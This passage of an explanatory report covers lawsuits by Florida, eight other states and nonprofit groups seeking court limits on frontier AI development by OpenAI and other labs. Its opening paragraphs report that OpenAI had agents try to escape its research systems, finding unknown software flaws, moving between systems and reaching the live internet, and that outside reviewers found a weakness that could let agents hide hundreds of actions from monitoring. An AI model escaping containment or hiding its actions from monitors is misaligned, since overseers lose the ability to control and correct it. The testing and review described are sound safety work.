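OpenAI had used the pause to have agents try to escape from its research systems. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that the agents found unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed what the agents found and tightened its network restrictions. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while evading its monitors.

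This weakens the case for an emergency order, because OpenAI stopped without one and made repairs. But the company also decided by itself when it was safe to continue. On 22 October two outside safety groups, METR and Redwood Research, reported that their pilot review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the ones that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes. Third-party approval would require someone outside the company to check before training continued.

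### How far an order would reach

An injunction would bind OpenAI but not its rivals. Other courts, even elsewhere in Florida, would not have to follow the Highlands County judge. A decision on appeal could bind Florida's trial courts, but judges in other states could still disagree. The more immediate effect would be political, since other attorneys general could model their requests on the order and show that a judge had been willing to sign it.

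### The lawsuits that followed

On 14 October, sixteen days after Florida's motion and before any ruling on it, eight more states sued OpenAI, each in its own courts (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis (2026), in *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*). They were Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Like Florida, they accuse OpenAI of misleading consumers and creating a public nuisance. They want the courts to bar it from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure that those models are aligned with human values, according to Report's *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users* (2026).

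That demand covers fewer models than Florida's, but its condition may be harder to meet. A third party can approve a list of safeguards, whereas no accepted test shows that a model shares human values.

The eight states probably didn't simply copy Florida's September motion. Sixteen days is a short time to prepare eight coordinated lawsuits, and 42 attorneys general had already subpoenaed OpenAI in June. Kansas's attorney general, Kris Kobach, also described the runaway agents in a court filing, according to RadarOnline's *OpenAI Hit With Lawsuit From 8 States* (2026), so the same incidents could have led several states to the same idea. Florida's example may still have made it easier to ask a court for limits on development. But the states also sued OpenAI, so even a successful demand would not extend those limits to another developer.

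On 12 November four nonprofit groups extended the demand to other developers. The Alliance for Secure AI, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen and the Heat Initiative sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX Super Intelligence in San Francisco under California's law against unfair business practices. *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026) reports that the groups want each company immediately banned from developing or deploying any system more capable than its current best model.

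Their lawsuit partly addresses OpenAI's objection that it was singled out, and a California court has a much clearer connection to companies that develop their models there. But the freeze would affect companies unevenly, because one whose best model trails the others would have to stay behind, even if its next model would only match what a rival already sells. The court would also need a way to compare models that are better at some tasks and worse at others.

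In 2023, before any of these cases, anonymous plaintiffs asked a federal court in California to suspend commercial access to OpenAI's products and their further development until the company met several conditions. One was an independent council that would approve uses of the products beforehand, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI sued over data collection practices*. Florida's request for outside approval closely resembles that proposal, although nothing shows that Uthmeier's office based its request on it.

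In a separate campaign, Uthmeier asked another Florida court in October for a temporary injunction requiring stronger protections for children on Meta's platforms. He also sued the messaging service Discord over child safety that month. He requested the same kind of court order against Meta as against OpenAI, but he did not ask the court to stop Meta from developing AI models.

Florida has no general AI law that would have made these demands unnecessary. Governor Ron DeSantis proposed an AI bill of rights in December 2025 to protect consumers and minors. It passed the state Senate but died in the House, whose speaker wanted to leave AI regulation to the federal government, as Hindustan Times reported. Kobach, by contrast, explained going to court in Kansas by saying "we are not going to hold our breath" for federal legislation, according to The Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI,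 Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*.
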